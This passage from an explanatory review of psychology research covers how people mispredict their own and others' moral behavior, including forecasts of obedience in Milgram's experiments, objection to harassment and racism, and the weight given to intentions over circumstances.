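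Whether people expect to be more honest than others depends on the situation. Martuza asked people to imagine that a store's self-checkout had charged them too little and to say whether they would leave without reporting it. He also asked how many out of 100 participants would do so. Nobody faced a real checkout, so the two forecasts can be compared only with each other, not with actual behavior. In three of the four versions of the scenario, people's forecasts of their own dishonesty and that of others differed by 3 points or less. In the fourth, they expected others to be about 10 points more dishonest than themselves.

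## Forecasts of obeying and objecting

People tend to overestimate how often others will cheat, but when an authority orders someone to do harm, they expect far less obedience from others than researchers observe. They expect even less from themselves. The holier-than-thou effect therefore also appears for obedience, but here people badly underestimate both their own obedience and that of others.

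### Milgram's experiment and what people expected

Most of the evidence concerns one famous experiment. Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, describes how he recruited 40 men from around New Haven, Connecticut, for a supposed study of memory and learning at Yale University. Each man met a second volunteer, who was really an accomplice, and a rigged draw always made the real volunteer the "teacher" and the accomplice the "learner". The session then went as follows:

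1. The experimenter straps the learner into a chair in the next room and attaches an electrode to his wrist.
2. The teacher reads out pairs of words and tests whether the learner remembers them.
3. After each wrong answer, the teacher presses a switch to give the learner a shock. There are 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts, and the teacher moves up one switch each time.
4. If the teacher objects, the experimenter gives up to four set replies, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the teacher still refuses after the fourth, the session ends.

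The learner deliberately gave wrong answers and received no shocks. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall and stopped answering, and the experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer.

Milgram described this procedure to 14 Yale seniors, all psychology majors, and asked them how 100 Americans of various occupations, aged 20 to 50, would behave. On average, the students expected 1.2 of the 100 to go all the way to 450 volts, and the most pessimistic expected 3. In the experiment, 26 of the 40 men (65 percent) went to 450 volts, and nobody stopped before 300.

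The students' forecast was about 64 percentage points too low. With only 40 men in the study, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 50 to 78 percent, but even the low end is far above the forecast. The wording of the question can't explain the error either. Milgram asked about a group of 100 people, and Critcher and Dunning found that people judge groups more harshly than individuals, so the wording should have raised the forecast.

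The seniors were predicting the behavior of strangers, many of them much older, so they were not strictly predicting what their peers would do. But other people made the same mistake. A Macmillan psychology textbook lists psychiatrists, college students and middle-class adults among the people Milgram surveyed. Milgram reports in *The Perils of Obedience* that the psychiatrists expected most participants to go no further than 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out. They expected 4 percent to reach 300 volts and about one in a thousand to reach 450.

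The psychiatrists were judging a version in which the teacher could hear the learner's protests through the wall. In that version, 25 of 40 men went to the end. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) puts that rate at about 500 times the psychiatrists' estimate, so their professional knowledge of the human mind evidently didn't help them predict it.

Milgram also asked people what they would do themselves. According to another Macmillan textbook, most were sure they would stop soon after the learner first showed pain.

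Forecasters may have been right that people would hate giving the shocks. Milgram saw participants sweat, tremble, stutter and dig their fingernails into their flesh, and 14 of the 40 had fits of nervous laughter. But the forecasters were wrong to expect such distress to make people stop. On Teper and colleagues' math test, strong bodily reactions accompanied less cheating than people had predicted, but most of Milgram's participants kept giving shocks despite theirs.

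### How much obedience there was to predict

The figure of 65 percent comes from one version of the experiment, and Milgram ran many others. Haslam and colleagues combined the 21 versions in which obeying meant going to 450 volts. Of the 740 participants, 43.6 percent did so, but the rate varied enormously between versions:

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else presses the switch while the participant reads the words | 92.5% |
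| Learner in the next room, without spoken protests | 65% |
| Learner protests from the next room | 62.5% |
| Learner sits in the same room | 40% |
| Participant holds the learner's hand to a shock plate | 30% |
| Experimenter leaves the room | 22.5% |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 15% |
| Two other teachers refuse to go on | 10% |
| Participant chooses the shock level | 2.5% |

The overall obedience rate of 43.6 percent depends on which versions Milgram ran and how many people he put in each. It would have been lower if he had run more versions in which other teachers rebelled. To measure a forecasting error, researchers should therefore compare a forecast with the result of the version that the forecasters read about. That result was 65 percent for Milgram's students and 62.5 percent for his psychiatrists.

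The table also suggests that the forecasts went wrong by underestimating the effect of orders. The students' 1.2 percent is lower than the rate in every version, but it is close to the 2.5 percent who gave the highest shock when participants were under no orders and could choose the level themselves.

Researchers still dispute what the participants' behavior meant. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis of the original recordings, which found that seemingly obedient participants broke the rules of the procedure most of the time. Pressing the last switch is therefore weaker evidence of faithful obedience than it seems. But Milgram's students were predicting how many people would press that switch, and those predictions were wrong whether or not participants followed the rest of the procedure.

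It would be a more serious problem if participants had realized that the shocks were fake. When Milgram asked them afterward how painful the last few shocks had been, their average answer was 13.42 on a 14-point scale. However, people who have just obeyed such orders might be reluctant to admit doubts, or might claim doubts they never had. According to an article in Scientific American, obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief in the experiment. If doubt had produced most of the obedience, the obedient participants should have reported less belief.

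Recent surveys of what people expect raise another difficulty, because they compare modern forecasts with the behavior of American men in the early 1960s. If people had become much more defiant since then, low forecasts might now be correct. Later experiments suggest otherwise:

- Econlib (2017) quotes an account of the psychologist Jerry Burger's 2009 replication with 70 adults, which stopped at 150 volts to spare them distress. Seventy percent were ready to go further, compared with 82.5 percent in Milgram's comparable version. In Milgram's experiment, 79 percent of those who passed 150 volts went all the way. If the same had held for Burger's participants, about 55 percent would have reached 450 volts.
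- In Poland, a team that included Dariusz Dolinski ran a partial replication in which 90 percent went to the highest level, The Psychologist reports. The shocks were weaker than Milgram's, as Behavioral Scientist's *How Would People Behave in Milgram's Experiment Today?* points out, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.
- FORRT's *Replicating Milgram*, an entry in a catalog of replications, lists a 2025 experiment by Tomasz Grzyb and colleagues in which obedience closely matched Milgram's levels.

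### Forecasts for oneself and for the average person

Milgram's surveys established that people underestimate obedience in general. Grzyb and Dolinski (2017), in *Beliefs about Obedience Levels in Studies Conducted within the Milgram Paradigm*, asked the same people about themselves and others. They showed 564 Polish adults a six-minute video that described Milgram's procedure but not his results. Participants then marked the last switch they thought the average person had pressed in such experiments and the last one they would press themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski excluded students and graduates of psychology, sociology and education, who might know the research too well.

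On average, participants predicted that they would stop at 102 volts and that the average person would stop at 182. These averages give the group of 89 participants who had already heard of Milgram's experiment the same weight as the group of 475 who had not. Weighting every participant equally lowers the averages to about 97 and 167 volts, a gap of about 70.

Both forecasts were much too low. The men in Milgram's 1963 experiment stopped at an average of 405 volts by his published counts, while The Open University gives 368 volts for his study. Even against the lower figure, the Polish forecasts were 266 volts too low for oneself and 186 volts too low for the average person. The forecasts for others were more accurate but still far off, whereas students' forecasts for their peers in Epley and Dunning's prisoner's dilemma were off by just 3 points.

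Participants also guessed where people of various nationalities would stop. They expected the average Pole to stop at 170 volts, the average German at 190 and the average Russian at 241, but the average English or French person at 134. They expected the English and French to be more defiant than Poles, so they weren't simply favoring their own country. But they rated themselves as more defiant than any of these groups. Even their forecast for Russians, the highest, was 127 volts below the average that The Open University gives.

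Some people are less inclined to claim they would resist. People usually see themselves as less capable of cruelty than others, but PsyPost (2022) reports on a study in which this tendency was weaker among people high in agentic narcissism, a form of self-admiration centered on power and ability.

### Knowing how the experiment turned out

The 89 people who had heard of Milgram's experiment make it possible to check whether knowledge improves the forecasts:

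| | Own stopping point | Average person's stopping point |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard of the experiment (89 people) | 111 volts | 203 volts |
| Had not heard of it (475 people) | 94 volts | 161 volts |

People who had heard of the experiment gave predictions for the average person that were 42 volts higher than those of people who had not. The two groups' predictions for themselves differed by 17 volts, which was not statistically significant. Grzyb and Dolinski conclude that people use what they know about obedience to predict others' behavior but not their own.

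That conclusion is a little too strong for these numbers. The gap between self and others was 92 volts in the informed group and 67 in the uninformed group, a difference of about 26 volts. The margin of error implied by the published tests is also about 26 volts, so it's barely possible that knowing about Milgram affected both forecasts equally. People who had read about Milgram may also have differed from the rest in other ways, such as education.

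The informed group also can't have made much use of Milgram's result. If 65 percent of people go to 450 volts, the average stopping point must be at least 0.65 × 450, or about 293 volts, even if everyone else refuses to give any shocks. The group's average forecast for others was 90 volts below this minimum. Grzyb and Dolinski asked only whether people had read about the experiment or seen a film about it, and many may have forgotten the figure or never learned it.

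In *Milgram shock-study imaginal replication*, Mazzocco, Reitler and their colleagues (2025) had 414 adults read an account of Milgram's experiment online and predict where they and the average person would stop. Half of the participants learned beforehand that 65 percent of Milgram's participants had obeyed to the end. Participants predicted much less obedience than Milgram found, and less for themselves than for the average person. Knowing Milgram's result made no significant difference to their predictions for themselves.

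Any one reader could reasonably expect to be among the 35 percent who stopped, but a large group of ordinary adults can't all be in that minority, so their average forecast for themselves should have risen.

The researchers' materials may have made it harder for readers to imagine obeying. *Basic Instructions for Participants* describes the scenario in the second person. You say that you don't want to continue, the experimenter insists, and you refuse again. Readers then say at what voltage, if any, they would "disobey and end the study". After reading about their own repeated refusals, they may find it natural to predict that they would stop early. This could have lowered the self-forecasts in both groups and made the 65 percent figure less likely to change them.

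People who know about the experiment might expect to defy the experimenter for another, more innocent reason. They might recognize the laboratory, the shock machine and the insistent man in the gray coat, and refuse to obey. But this can't explain why people who had never heard of Milgram also expected to stop so early.

In *Why Did He Do It?* (Bierbrauer, 1979), people watched a faithful re-enactment of a session in which the teacher obeyed to the end, but still greatly underestimated how many others would obey in the same situation. They seem to have attributed his obedience to the kind of person he was rather than to the pressure he was under.

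Schools often teach Milgram's work as a warning about what people do under pressure. Grzyb and Dolinski fear that pupils will learn that other people can behave cruelly but will not apply the lesson to themselves.

### An unethical request at a Dutch university

Milgram's participants and the people who forecast their behavior usually came from different populations, and often from different countries and decades. Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange avoided most of this problem in a 2012 experiment with students in the Netherlands. *On the dynamics of disobedience* (2017), a follow-up by Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, describes the task. An experimenter wanted volunteers for a study of sensory deprivation, in which people spend a long time unable to see or hear anything. He made it clear that this could be dangerous. He then asked each student to write an enthusiastic message persuading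 fellow students to take part, and said he would hide the risks from the people he was recruiting.

Students could write the message, refuse, or report the experimenter to an ethics committee by putting a form in a mailbox. Of the 149 students who faced the choice, 77 percent wrote the message. A separate group of 138 students read about the situation and forecast what they and an average student at their university would do. Storyboard That, an educational website, gives their answers:

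| Response | Expected it of themselves | Expected it of an average student | What students did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the message | 3.6% | 18.8% | 77% |
| Refuse | 31.9% | 43.9% | 14% |
| Report the experimenter | 64.5% | 37.3% | 9% |

Nearly two-thirds of the forecasters thought they would report the experimenter, about seven times the share of students who did. They were less confident that an average student would report him, so they again rated themselves above their peers. Fewer than one in five thought an average student would write the message, but more than three-quarters of students did.

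The middle column gives the share of forecasters who named each response for their peers, so it has the same rounding problem as yes-or-no self-forecasts, and the forecasters may have expected more obedience than 18.8 percent. Even so, more than 80 percent of them failed to pick obedience, which was more common than the other two responses combined.

The experiment also put much less pressure on students than Milgram's did. No victim was strapped to a chair, and the harm would come later, to people the students couldn't see. This distance may have made it easier to go along, and forecasters who focused on how wrong the request was could easily have missed its effect. The students who obeyed, refused and reported didn't differ significantly in the personal traits the researchers measured, so those traits would have been little help in guessing which students would resist.

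### The same request in Palermo

Bocchiaro and Zimbardo repeated the task with 600 students at the University of Palermo, in Italy, whom they randomly assigned to six equal groups. One group read about the request, and 86 percent said they would refuse. In the group that faced the ordinary version of the request, 21 percent refused.

Both groups came from the same pool, and chance could have shifted the 65-point error in students' self-predictions by only about 10 points. But the students predicted only their own behavior, so the experiment doesn't show what they expected of their peers.

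Bocchiaro and Zimbardo suggest two reasons for caution. Asking "What would you do?" may have hinted to forecasters that something was wrong and that the situation called for unusual action. Students who met the experimenter may have found him likable and thought of the message as a favor to him. Both would contribute to the gap between forecast and behavior, but forecasters arguably should have foreseen the second, since people who make unethical requests are often likable.

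In the other four groups, the researchers changed the situation to make refusing easier:

| Situation | Refused |
|---|---|
| Two other students in the room refuse first | 76% |
| The experimenter also asks for help at a series of long meetings | 59% |
| The student has just turned down another unethical request | 42% |
| The experimenter mentions that an earlier student refused | 26% |
| None of these | 21% |

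Students who imagined facing the request alone forecast 86 percent defiance. Among students who actually faced it, only those who saw two others refuse came close to that rate. Some students also refused for reasons that had little to do with morals. One called the sensory deprivation research "useful and valuable" and refused only because of the extra meetings.

### Objecting to harassment

People also overestimate how firmly they would object when someone mistreats them. Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001), in *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, asked 197 young women to imagine a job interview in which a man asks three sexually harassing questions: whether they have a boyfriend, whether people find them desirable, and whether women should wear bras to work. The researchers told the women to write how they thought they would react, rather than how they should.

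The researchers then advertised a research assistant job and interviewed 50 women who believed it was real. A male interviewer asked 25 of them the three harassing questions, mixed in with ordinary ones. The other 25 got equally surprising but nonsexual questions, such as whether people found them morbid.

| Response to the harassing questions | Imagined | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer at least one | 68% | 0% |
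| Ask why he asked, or say the question was irrelevant | 62% | 40% |
| Leave the interview | 16% | 0% |
| Confront him rudely | 12% | 0% |
| Report him to a supervisor | 6% | 0% |

With only 25 women, an observed rate of zero means the true rate could be as high as about 12 percent, which is still far below 68 percent. The women were also less confrontational than the 40 percent figure for questioning the interviewer suggests. Most who questioned him waited until he invited questions at the end, and only about three of the 25 challenged him on the spot.

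Woodzicka and LaFrance found a likely reason in the women's emotions. Of the women who imagined the interview, 27 percent expected to feel angry and 2 percent afraid, while of those who went through it, 16 percent reported anger and 40 percent reported some fear. The more afraid a woman was, the less likely she was to confront the interviewer (a correlation of −0.40), while anger made no detectable difference.

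Women who wanted the job also had a practical reason to stay polite, so their silence shouldn't be counted as a moral failure. The study still shows how far people can misjudge their own conduct when they face someone with power over them. It measured only self-forecasts, and it didn't randomly assign women to imagine or attend the interview. The interviewees were also older than the women who imagined it, with an average age of 22 compared with 19, although this is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

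### Objecting to racism

In a 2009 experiment by Kerry Kawakami and colleagues, a black actor and a white actor posed as fellow participants. While leaving the room, the black actor lightly bumped the white actor, who then made a racist remark about him, said something milder or said nothing. Participants later chose one of the two men as a partner for a task. Other people read about the scene or watched it on video and predicted how they would react.

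These forecasters expected the racist remark to upset them very much, and most said they would avoid the man who made it. The people in the room were much less upset, and most of them chose him as their partner. Elizabeth Dunn, one of the researchers, told Medical News Today that witnesses may protect themselves from bad feelings by treating such a remark as a joke. In *Confronting intergroup bias*, Kawakami, Karmali and Vaccarino (2019) later reviewed research on racism and sexism and found that people often overestimate how strongly acts of prejudice will affect them.

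The experiment tested a mild form of disapproval. National Geographic's *People overestimate their reactions to racism* notes that nobody asked the witnesses to confront the speaker. They only had to choose someone else to work with, which takes less courage than refusing an experimenter or an employer, and most didn't. Fear is therefore a less convincing explanation here than it is for the job interview.

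Like the harassment study, the experiment compared behavior only with self-forecasts, so it can't show whether people would have predicted other witnesses more accurately. There is some indirect evidence about how people judge others in such situations. According to Live Science's *Would You Stand Up to a Sexual Harasser?*, the business ethics researcher Ann Tenbrunsel and her colleagues found that the more strongly people expect to stand up to a harasser, the more harshly they judge women who don't. They blame a woman for staying silent because they believe they would have spoken up, but Tenbrunsel says "chances are good they would not have."

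## Why intentions count for too much and situations for too little

One explanation for these errors concerns how people put a forecast together. Suppose a researcher asks a student whether she will give blood at a campus clinic in two weeks. Her reasoning might go like this:

1. She consults her present intention and finds that she means to go.
2. She imagines going to the clinic and giving blood.
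3. She lowers her estimate for things that could intervene, such as a deadline or a cold, but not by enough.

If the researcher asks the student about a classmate, the student doesn't know what he intends, so she has to rely on what she knows about students in general. Many are busy or dislike needles, and few gave blood last year. Her forecast for him is less hopeful and, on this account, usually more accurate. People understand fairly well what constrains others but exempt themselves, which Dunning calls misguided exceptionalism.

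Imagining the act can add to the error. People who picture a future event tend to focus on a few of its features and overlook the rest, which psychologists call focalism. Teper gives the example of people who imagine winning the lottery and forget how much of daily life would stay the same. The student may likewise picture the nurse and the chair but overlook the walk across campus in the rain.

### How closely behavior follows intentions

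Sheeran and Webb (2016) define a behavioral intention as an instruction that people give themselves to perform a particular action. Intentions are a reasonable starting point for predicting behavior. Prestwich and colleagues (2015) describe an analysis of 422 studies with 82,107 participants, in which intentions explained an average of 28 percent of the variation in behavior, a correlation of about 0.53, which is high for psychology. For health behavior, the US National Cancer Institute reports that intentions leave 70 to 80 percent of the variation unexplained, and notes that intentions predict better when they stay stable over time.

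These correlations may exaggerate how much intentions matter, because people who intend to exercise may also have more free time or live nearer a gym. Prestwich and colleagues also describe an analysis of 47 experiments in which researchers changed people's intentions. Medium-to-large changes in intention produced only small-to-medium changes in behavior. People who feel much more determined than last week will therefore probably act only somewhat differently.

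Koehler and Poon (2006), in *Self-Predictions Overweight the Strength of Current Intentions*, found that people don't make this allowance. About two weeks before a blood donation clinic, the pair asked university students how strongly they intended to give blood and how likely they were to do it. The students' forecasts followed their intentions very closely. Donations rose less steeply with intention than the forecasts did, and only 20 percent of the students gave blood.

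In another experiment, Koehler and Poon asked people how likely they were to take part in an online survey for a student's research project. They told some that their help was crucial and others that it was merely helpful. They also sent some people a reminder just before the survey began.

| What the researchers changed | Forecasts | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| Said that the person's help was crucial | Rose | Changed little |
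| Promised and sent a reminder | Changed little | Rose substantially |

Knowing that the student depended on them made people want to help more, so they predicted they would be more likely to. The reminder didn't change their motives but kept them from forgetting. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers varied the intention and the reminder separately, and the intention mainly affected predictions while the reminder mainly affected whether people helped.

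### When strong intentions make forecasts too optimistic

Giving intentions too much weight doesn't always make people too optimistic. In this invented example, students with strong intentions forecast too much good conduct and students with weak intentions forecast too little:

| Intention to give blood | Forecast | Real chance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% | 70% | +20 points |
| Weak | 10% | 30% | −20 points |

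In a class with equal numbers of students with strong and weak intentions, the errors would cancel out. But if 80 of 100 students had strong intentions, the average forecast would be 74 percent and the behavior rate 62 percent, so students would overestimate themselves by 12 points on average. This overestimate depends on most people intending to do the act, which is probably true of many of the generous acts in these experiments.

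People also overestimate their chances of carrying out many ordinary plans. The Conversation's *The road to failure is paved with good intentions* describes a telephone survey in which people named a household task or leisure activity they wanted to complete within three months. On average they gave themselves a two-thirds chance of finishing, but 31 percent did. The same researchers interviewed shoppers leaving a hardware store with supplies for a home project. They forecast a 92 percent chance of finishing within a month, and 75 percent did.

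Nearly 80 percent of those shoppers rated the strength of their intention to finish at the top of the scale. This group overestimated their chances of finishing by 18 points, while the less determined shoppers overestimated theirs by 10. With only 130 shoppers, that difference could be due to chance, but in the larger telephone survey the error clearly grew with the strength of the intention. Few people see painting a living room as a moral matter, so at least part of the error in moral self-forecasts probably has causes unrelated to morality.

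Asking some respondents to rate the likely obstacles and competing demands on their time before they made a forecast did not lower their forecasts. In the telephone survey, people also judged three months later that the obstacles had been about as serious as they had expected.

In a third study, which used a stronger intervention, students read a list of things that might prevent them from giving blood, such as forgetting about the clinic or being too afraid of needles. The list made them more willing to agree that something might stop them, but it didn't change their forecasts or weaken the link between their forecasts and their intentions.

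People can evidently name the obstacles and still adjust their predictions too little. Part of the reason may be that they can't name many obstacles in advance, such as a burst pipe on the weekend set aside for painting. The student in the example needs to recognize only that something often gets in the way, even if she can't foresee what will keep her from the clinic, and that her determination is therefore a weaker guide than it feels.

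People seem to have distinguished, at least a little, between "How likely are you to do it?" and "Do you mean to do it?", and these results would mean less if they hadn't. Among the shoppers, forecasts correlated at 0.36 with what people later did, while intention ratings correlated at only 0.22. The telephone survey showed a smaller difference in the same direction.

### Credit for meaning well

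These findings on plans cover only people's forecasts about themselves, so they can't show that intentions count for more in self-forecasts than in peer forecasts. Kruger and Gilovich (2004) come closer to showing this in five studies of how people judge whether someone has a desirable trait. Participants gave themselves more credit for good intentions than they gave others, which led them to rate themselves more favorably.

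Someone who meant to visit a sick friend but never went may still count the intention as a sign of kindness, while judging a neighbor by whether the neighbor went. Kruger and Gilovich studied ratings of character, not forecasts, but the same habit could keep people's forecasts of their own behavior from improving. People who credit themselves for an intention they didn't carry out have little reason to expect less of themselves next time.

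Dunning also cites Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler, who found that people think their own futures are more open than other people's, and that they expect their intentions and desires to shape their futures more than similar ones will shape other people's.

Koehler, White and John (2011), in *Good Intentions, Optimistic Self-Predictions, and Missed Opportunities*, tested whether this leads people to turn down useful help. Dunning describes their study of a service that gave people savings tips and constantly monitored their finances. Participants thought the service would make almost no difference to whether they met their own budget goals, but would make others 17 percent more likely to meet theirs. When the researchers gave the service to a random sample of participants, it made them about 11 percent more likely to succeed.

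Forecasts for others were 6 points too high and forecasts for oneself were about 11 points too low, so people judged the service's effect somewhat more accurately when they imagined someone else using it. Any one participant might have been disciplined enough to need no help, but not all of them could have been, since the service helped people drawn from the same group.

Many people could use such help. *Predictions on the go*, a paper on spending forecasts, reports that 35 percent of forecasters in a study by Koehler and colleagues missed their summer savings goal, and that people in another study underestimated their weekly spending by about 30 percent.

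People undervalue reminders in the same way. In *Great Expectations*, a University of Waterloo thesis, Wudarzewski found that participants typically benefited from a reminder to complete a task but accepted one only when it was free. They also gave too little weight to the delay before the task, which affected whether they came back to do it. Their decisions depended strongly on how desirable the task seemed, which did not predict whether they finished.

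### The spilled jigsaw puzzle

In *Considering the Situation*, Balcetis and Dunning (2013) tested whether people allow for circumstances when they predict others' behavior but not when they predict their own. They described to students a scene in which a research assistant spills a box of jigsaw pieces. The student is either alone with the assistant or sitting in a group of three. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people are less likely to help when others are present. Each person hesitates, sees the others doing nothing, and takes this as a sign that no help is needed.

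The students said how likely they were to help and what percentage of other students would. Balcetis and Dunning then staged the accident. Dunning gives these results:

| | Alone | In a group | Effect of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-forecast | About 90% | About 90% | About 0 |
| Peer forecast | 72% | 50% | −22 points |
| Students who helped | 50% | 23% | −27 points |
| Self-error | About +40 points | About +67 points | |
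| Peer error | +22 points | +27 points | |

The students predicted that being in a group would reduce their peers' helping by 22 percentage points, close to the actual 27, but they greatly overestimated how many would help, both alone and in a group. They expected half of their peers to help in a group, which was the share who helped when alone. Fewer than a quarter helped in a group. The students had a good sense of how much the group changed helping without knowing how common helping was.

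Students' forecasts for their peers look less accurate in relative terms. Actual helping fell by more than half, from 50 to 23 percent, while the forecast for peers fell by less than a third. By either measure, students missed the effect entirely when predicting their own behavior, so the holier-than-thou gap more than doubled, from 18 points when they imagined being alone to 40 when they imagined being in a group.

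The students gave their self-forecasts as a likelihood, so the rounding that complicates yes-or-no answers about daffodils can't explain these errors. But the design may have made the students seem better at predicting their peers than they were. They saw both versions of the scene, which gave them a hint that the size of the group mattered. Someone who imagined only the group version might not have thought of it. The same hint makes the self-forecasts more surprising, because the students had reason to consider the group and still expected it to make no difference to them.

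### Moods, anonymity and a 10-year-old girl

*Why we're better at predicting other people's behaviour than our own* (Jarrett, 2012) summarizes two other studies in which Balcetis and Dunning changed different circumstances. In one, a dull video put some students in a bad mood before they had the chance to donate part of their fee. These students gave 23 percent less than students in a good mood. In the other, students marked their own quiz, and those who could do so anonymously cheated more.

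In both studies, students making forecasts expected the circumstances to affect their peers, but underestimated how much. They thought they themselves would give the same amount in either mood and would be no more likely to cheat if nobody could identify them. Three quite different circumstances produced the same result, so something peculiar to jigsaw puzzles is less likely to explain it.

People do, however, consider some features of a situation when they predict their own behavior. Students in Epley and Dunning's study expected to be more considerate if the person they could leave with an unpleasant task was a 10-year-old girl, but the person's age had no detectable effect on what students did.

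Koehler and Poon's survey experiment suggests why. The girl's age, like the news that someone's help is crucial, changes what a decent person would want to do, while a bad mood or two silent bystanders only make it harder for people to do what they think is right. If people's predictions about themselves start from their intentions, those predictions should respond strongly to reasons for acting and weakly to whatever helps or hinders the act. This explanation fits all of these results better than the simpler claim that people ignore situations when they think about themselves.

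### Feelings that are missing at the time of the forecast

A feeling that people don't have when they predict their behavior can later keep them from acting as they intended. Someone who is calm underestimates how much fear, pain or craving would change their behavior, an error psychologists call an empathy gap. Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2012) studied this error in *The Illusion of Courage in Self-Predictions* using embarrassment, which people might be expected to understand well because they have felt it so often.

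They offered 61 students $2 to tell their class a funny story in five days' time. Of the 30 who decided in an ordinary state of mind, 10 agreed. When the day came, six of those 10 backed out, and no one who had declined changed their mind. The other 31 students decided just after watching a frightening 82-second clip from *The Shining*. Only two agreed, and neither went through with it.

Although the clip was unrelated to telling stories, Van Boven and colleagues argue that it made students feel the kind of anxiety they would feel in front of the class, so they could better judge how it would affect them. In a second experiment, with 207 students, some had a real choice about whether to dance alone in front of the class to a James Brown song, while others imagined having that choice.

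| | Would dance for $2 | Average price for dancing |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined the choice | 33% | $8.68 |
| Imagined it after a frightening or angering film | 12% | $17.01 |
| Had the real choice | 3% | $33.34 |

The films removed about two-thirds of the error as measured by the percentages, but less as measured by the prices. A film roughly doubled the price that students asked, while the real prospect of facing an audience nearly quadrupled it, so a film clip is evidently a weak substitute.

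Exercise had the opposite effect. It reduces anxiety and temporarily makes people more confident, and 79 percent of people leaving a university gym said they would dance for $5, compared with 50 percent of those about to exercise. Nobody in that experiment had to dance, so it shows that a state of mind can change people's forecasts, but it doesn't show how wrong either group's forecasts were.

Fear might also make people less willing to do things in general, not just embarrassing ones. Van Boven and colleagues checked this by asking 82 students how willing they were to dance and to do a tedious job, transcribing interviews. After the frightening clip, willingness to dance was about 16 points lower and willingness to transcribe about 5 points lower. They take this as evidence that the fear particularly affected willingness to do embarrassing things. But the check is weak because, with only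 about 40 students in each group, chance could easily produce a difference of that size between the two drops.

Dancing for money isn't a moral act, but embarrassment matters in many moral situations. Van Boven and colleagues note that other psychologists have blamed it for people's failure to help in emergencies and to disobey authority. Refusing to continue in Milgram's laboratory meant contradicting a scientist to his face, which is easier to imagine than to do. Women expected to be angry in the job interview that Woodzicka and LaFrance staged, but those who went through it were more often afraid.

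### When people misjudge others even more than themselves

If empathy gaps affect forecasts about oneself, they could also affect forecasts about others, because people may use their own imagined reactions as a guide. Van Boven, Loewenstein and Dunning (2005), in *The illusion of courage in social predictions*, offered students $5 to mime something, such as a blender or a willow tree, in front of a large lecture class. In a second experiment, the students could dance on stage instead. Half of the students in each experiment had a real choice and the others imagined it. The forecasts below come from those who imagined it:

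| | Self-forecast | Peer forecast | Students who agreed | Self-error | Peer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miming | 31% | 43% | 15% | +16 points | +28 points |
| Dancing | 31% | 36% | 8% | +23 points | +27 points |

Here the peer forecasts were less accurate than the self-forecasts. The two forecasts for dancing were close, but the peer forecast was also further off on price. Students who imagined the choice said they would need about $21 to dance and guessed that another student would do it for about $13, while those with a real choice asked for about $53.

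The researchers also asked the students how much they had thought about being judged by the audience, and how much they believed another student had. The price students guessed for the other student was closely related to their own price. Once the researchers accounted for the students' own prices, the guesses were unrelated to how much they believed the other student had thought about being judged. The students seem to have started from their own reaction and adjusted it because they believed other people are less easily embarrassed.

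In these experiments, people predicted others' behavior largely from their own, which is a problem for the idea that people predict others from circumstances and themselves from intentions. The students also expected others to be bolder than themselves, the reverse of the usual gap.

A broader version of the idea can explain both results. People can't see others' good intentions, so they expect others to be less generous than themselves. They also can't see others' anxiety, so they expect others to be bolder. Dunning makes the related point that people know about their own doubts and inhibitions but don't realize that others have similar ones. Peer forecasts should then be too low when the hidden intention or feeling would encourage the act, and too high when it would prevent it. Whether they are more accurate than self-forecasts would depend on which feelings matter most in the situation.

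### What experience changes

In another paper, *A Mile in Moccasins* (2008), Balcetis and Dunning report four studies in which participants judged people's personalities from how they behaved in a particular situation. Participants who had been in that situation themselves drew less extreme and less mistaken conclusions. Balcetis and Dunning think that experience taught them how much the situation constrains what people do.

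Dunning gives charity as an example. When people predict who will donate, they attribute giving to character and attitudes. Once they have had the chance to donate themselves, they attribute it more to the circumstances.

The people without experience gave too much weight to character and too little to the situation when they judged others, whereas students in the jigsaw study allowed for the effect of a group on their peers. This apparent contradiction may come from the questions asked. The jigsaw study asked what percentage of students would help, and Critcher and Dunning argue that this wording tends to bring social pressures to mind. People may allow for circumstances when they forecast a percentage but overlook them when they explain what one individual did.

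Feeling reluctant themselves also does little to convince people that others are reluctant too. In the dancing experiment, students who had a real choice guessed that another student would dance for about $19. That is more than the $13 guessed by students who only imagined the choice, but far below the actual average of $53.

### Where this account predicts the wrong result

Milgram's students expected almost nobody to give the strongest shock. If people allow for circumstances when they think about others, the students should have foreseen that an insistent experimenter would make many people obey. They may have missed this partly because the situation was unfamiliar. Most people have seen bystanders hang back or a bad mood make someone less generous, but few have watched a scientist order a stranger to hurt someone. If this explanation is right, people can predict the effects of circumstances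 they have often observed but have little idea how other circumstances affect behavior.

The account fits the evidence on cultural differences better. It predicts smaller errors among people who see themselves as bound by roles and obligations, and Balcetis and colleagues found smaller errors among people from collectivist cultures.

Cheating is the hardest behavior for this account to explain. Most people presumably intend to be honest, so if they rely on their intentions, they should forecast too little cheating. That may have happened with the self-marked quiz, since Jarrett reports that students overestimated their own altruism across all three studies. But on Teper and colleagues' math test, students forecast far more cheating than occurred. In the mind game, self-forecasts were about right on average, although the account predicts an error there too.

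Forecasts of other people's cheating don't fit this explanation either. Martuza and colleagues found that people usually overestimate how much others cheat. Someone who notices that others could gain from a lie without being caught, but can't see the scruples that hold them back, would make this mistake. So paying attention to circumstances helps only if people correctly judge how strongly those circumstances affect behavior.

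The empathy gap fits the math test results better than the emphasis on intentions does, because guilt or nervousness could stop people from cheating just as embarrassment stops them from dancing. Teper reports that when researchers made forecasters believe their hearts were beating fast, their forecasts came closer to actual behavior. People who were more aware of their emotions also made more accurate forecasts. But researchers can't use the empathy gap to predict the direction of an error unless they know which feeling is missing from the forecast.

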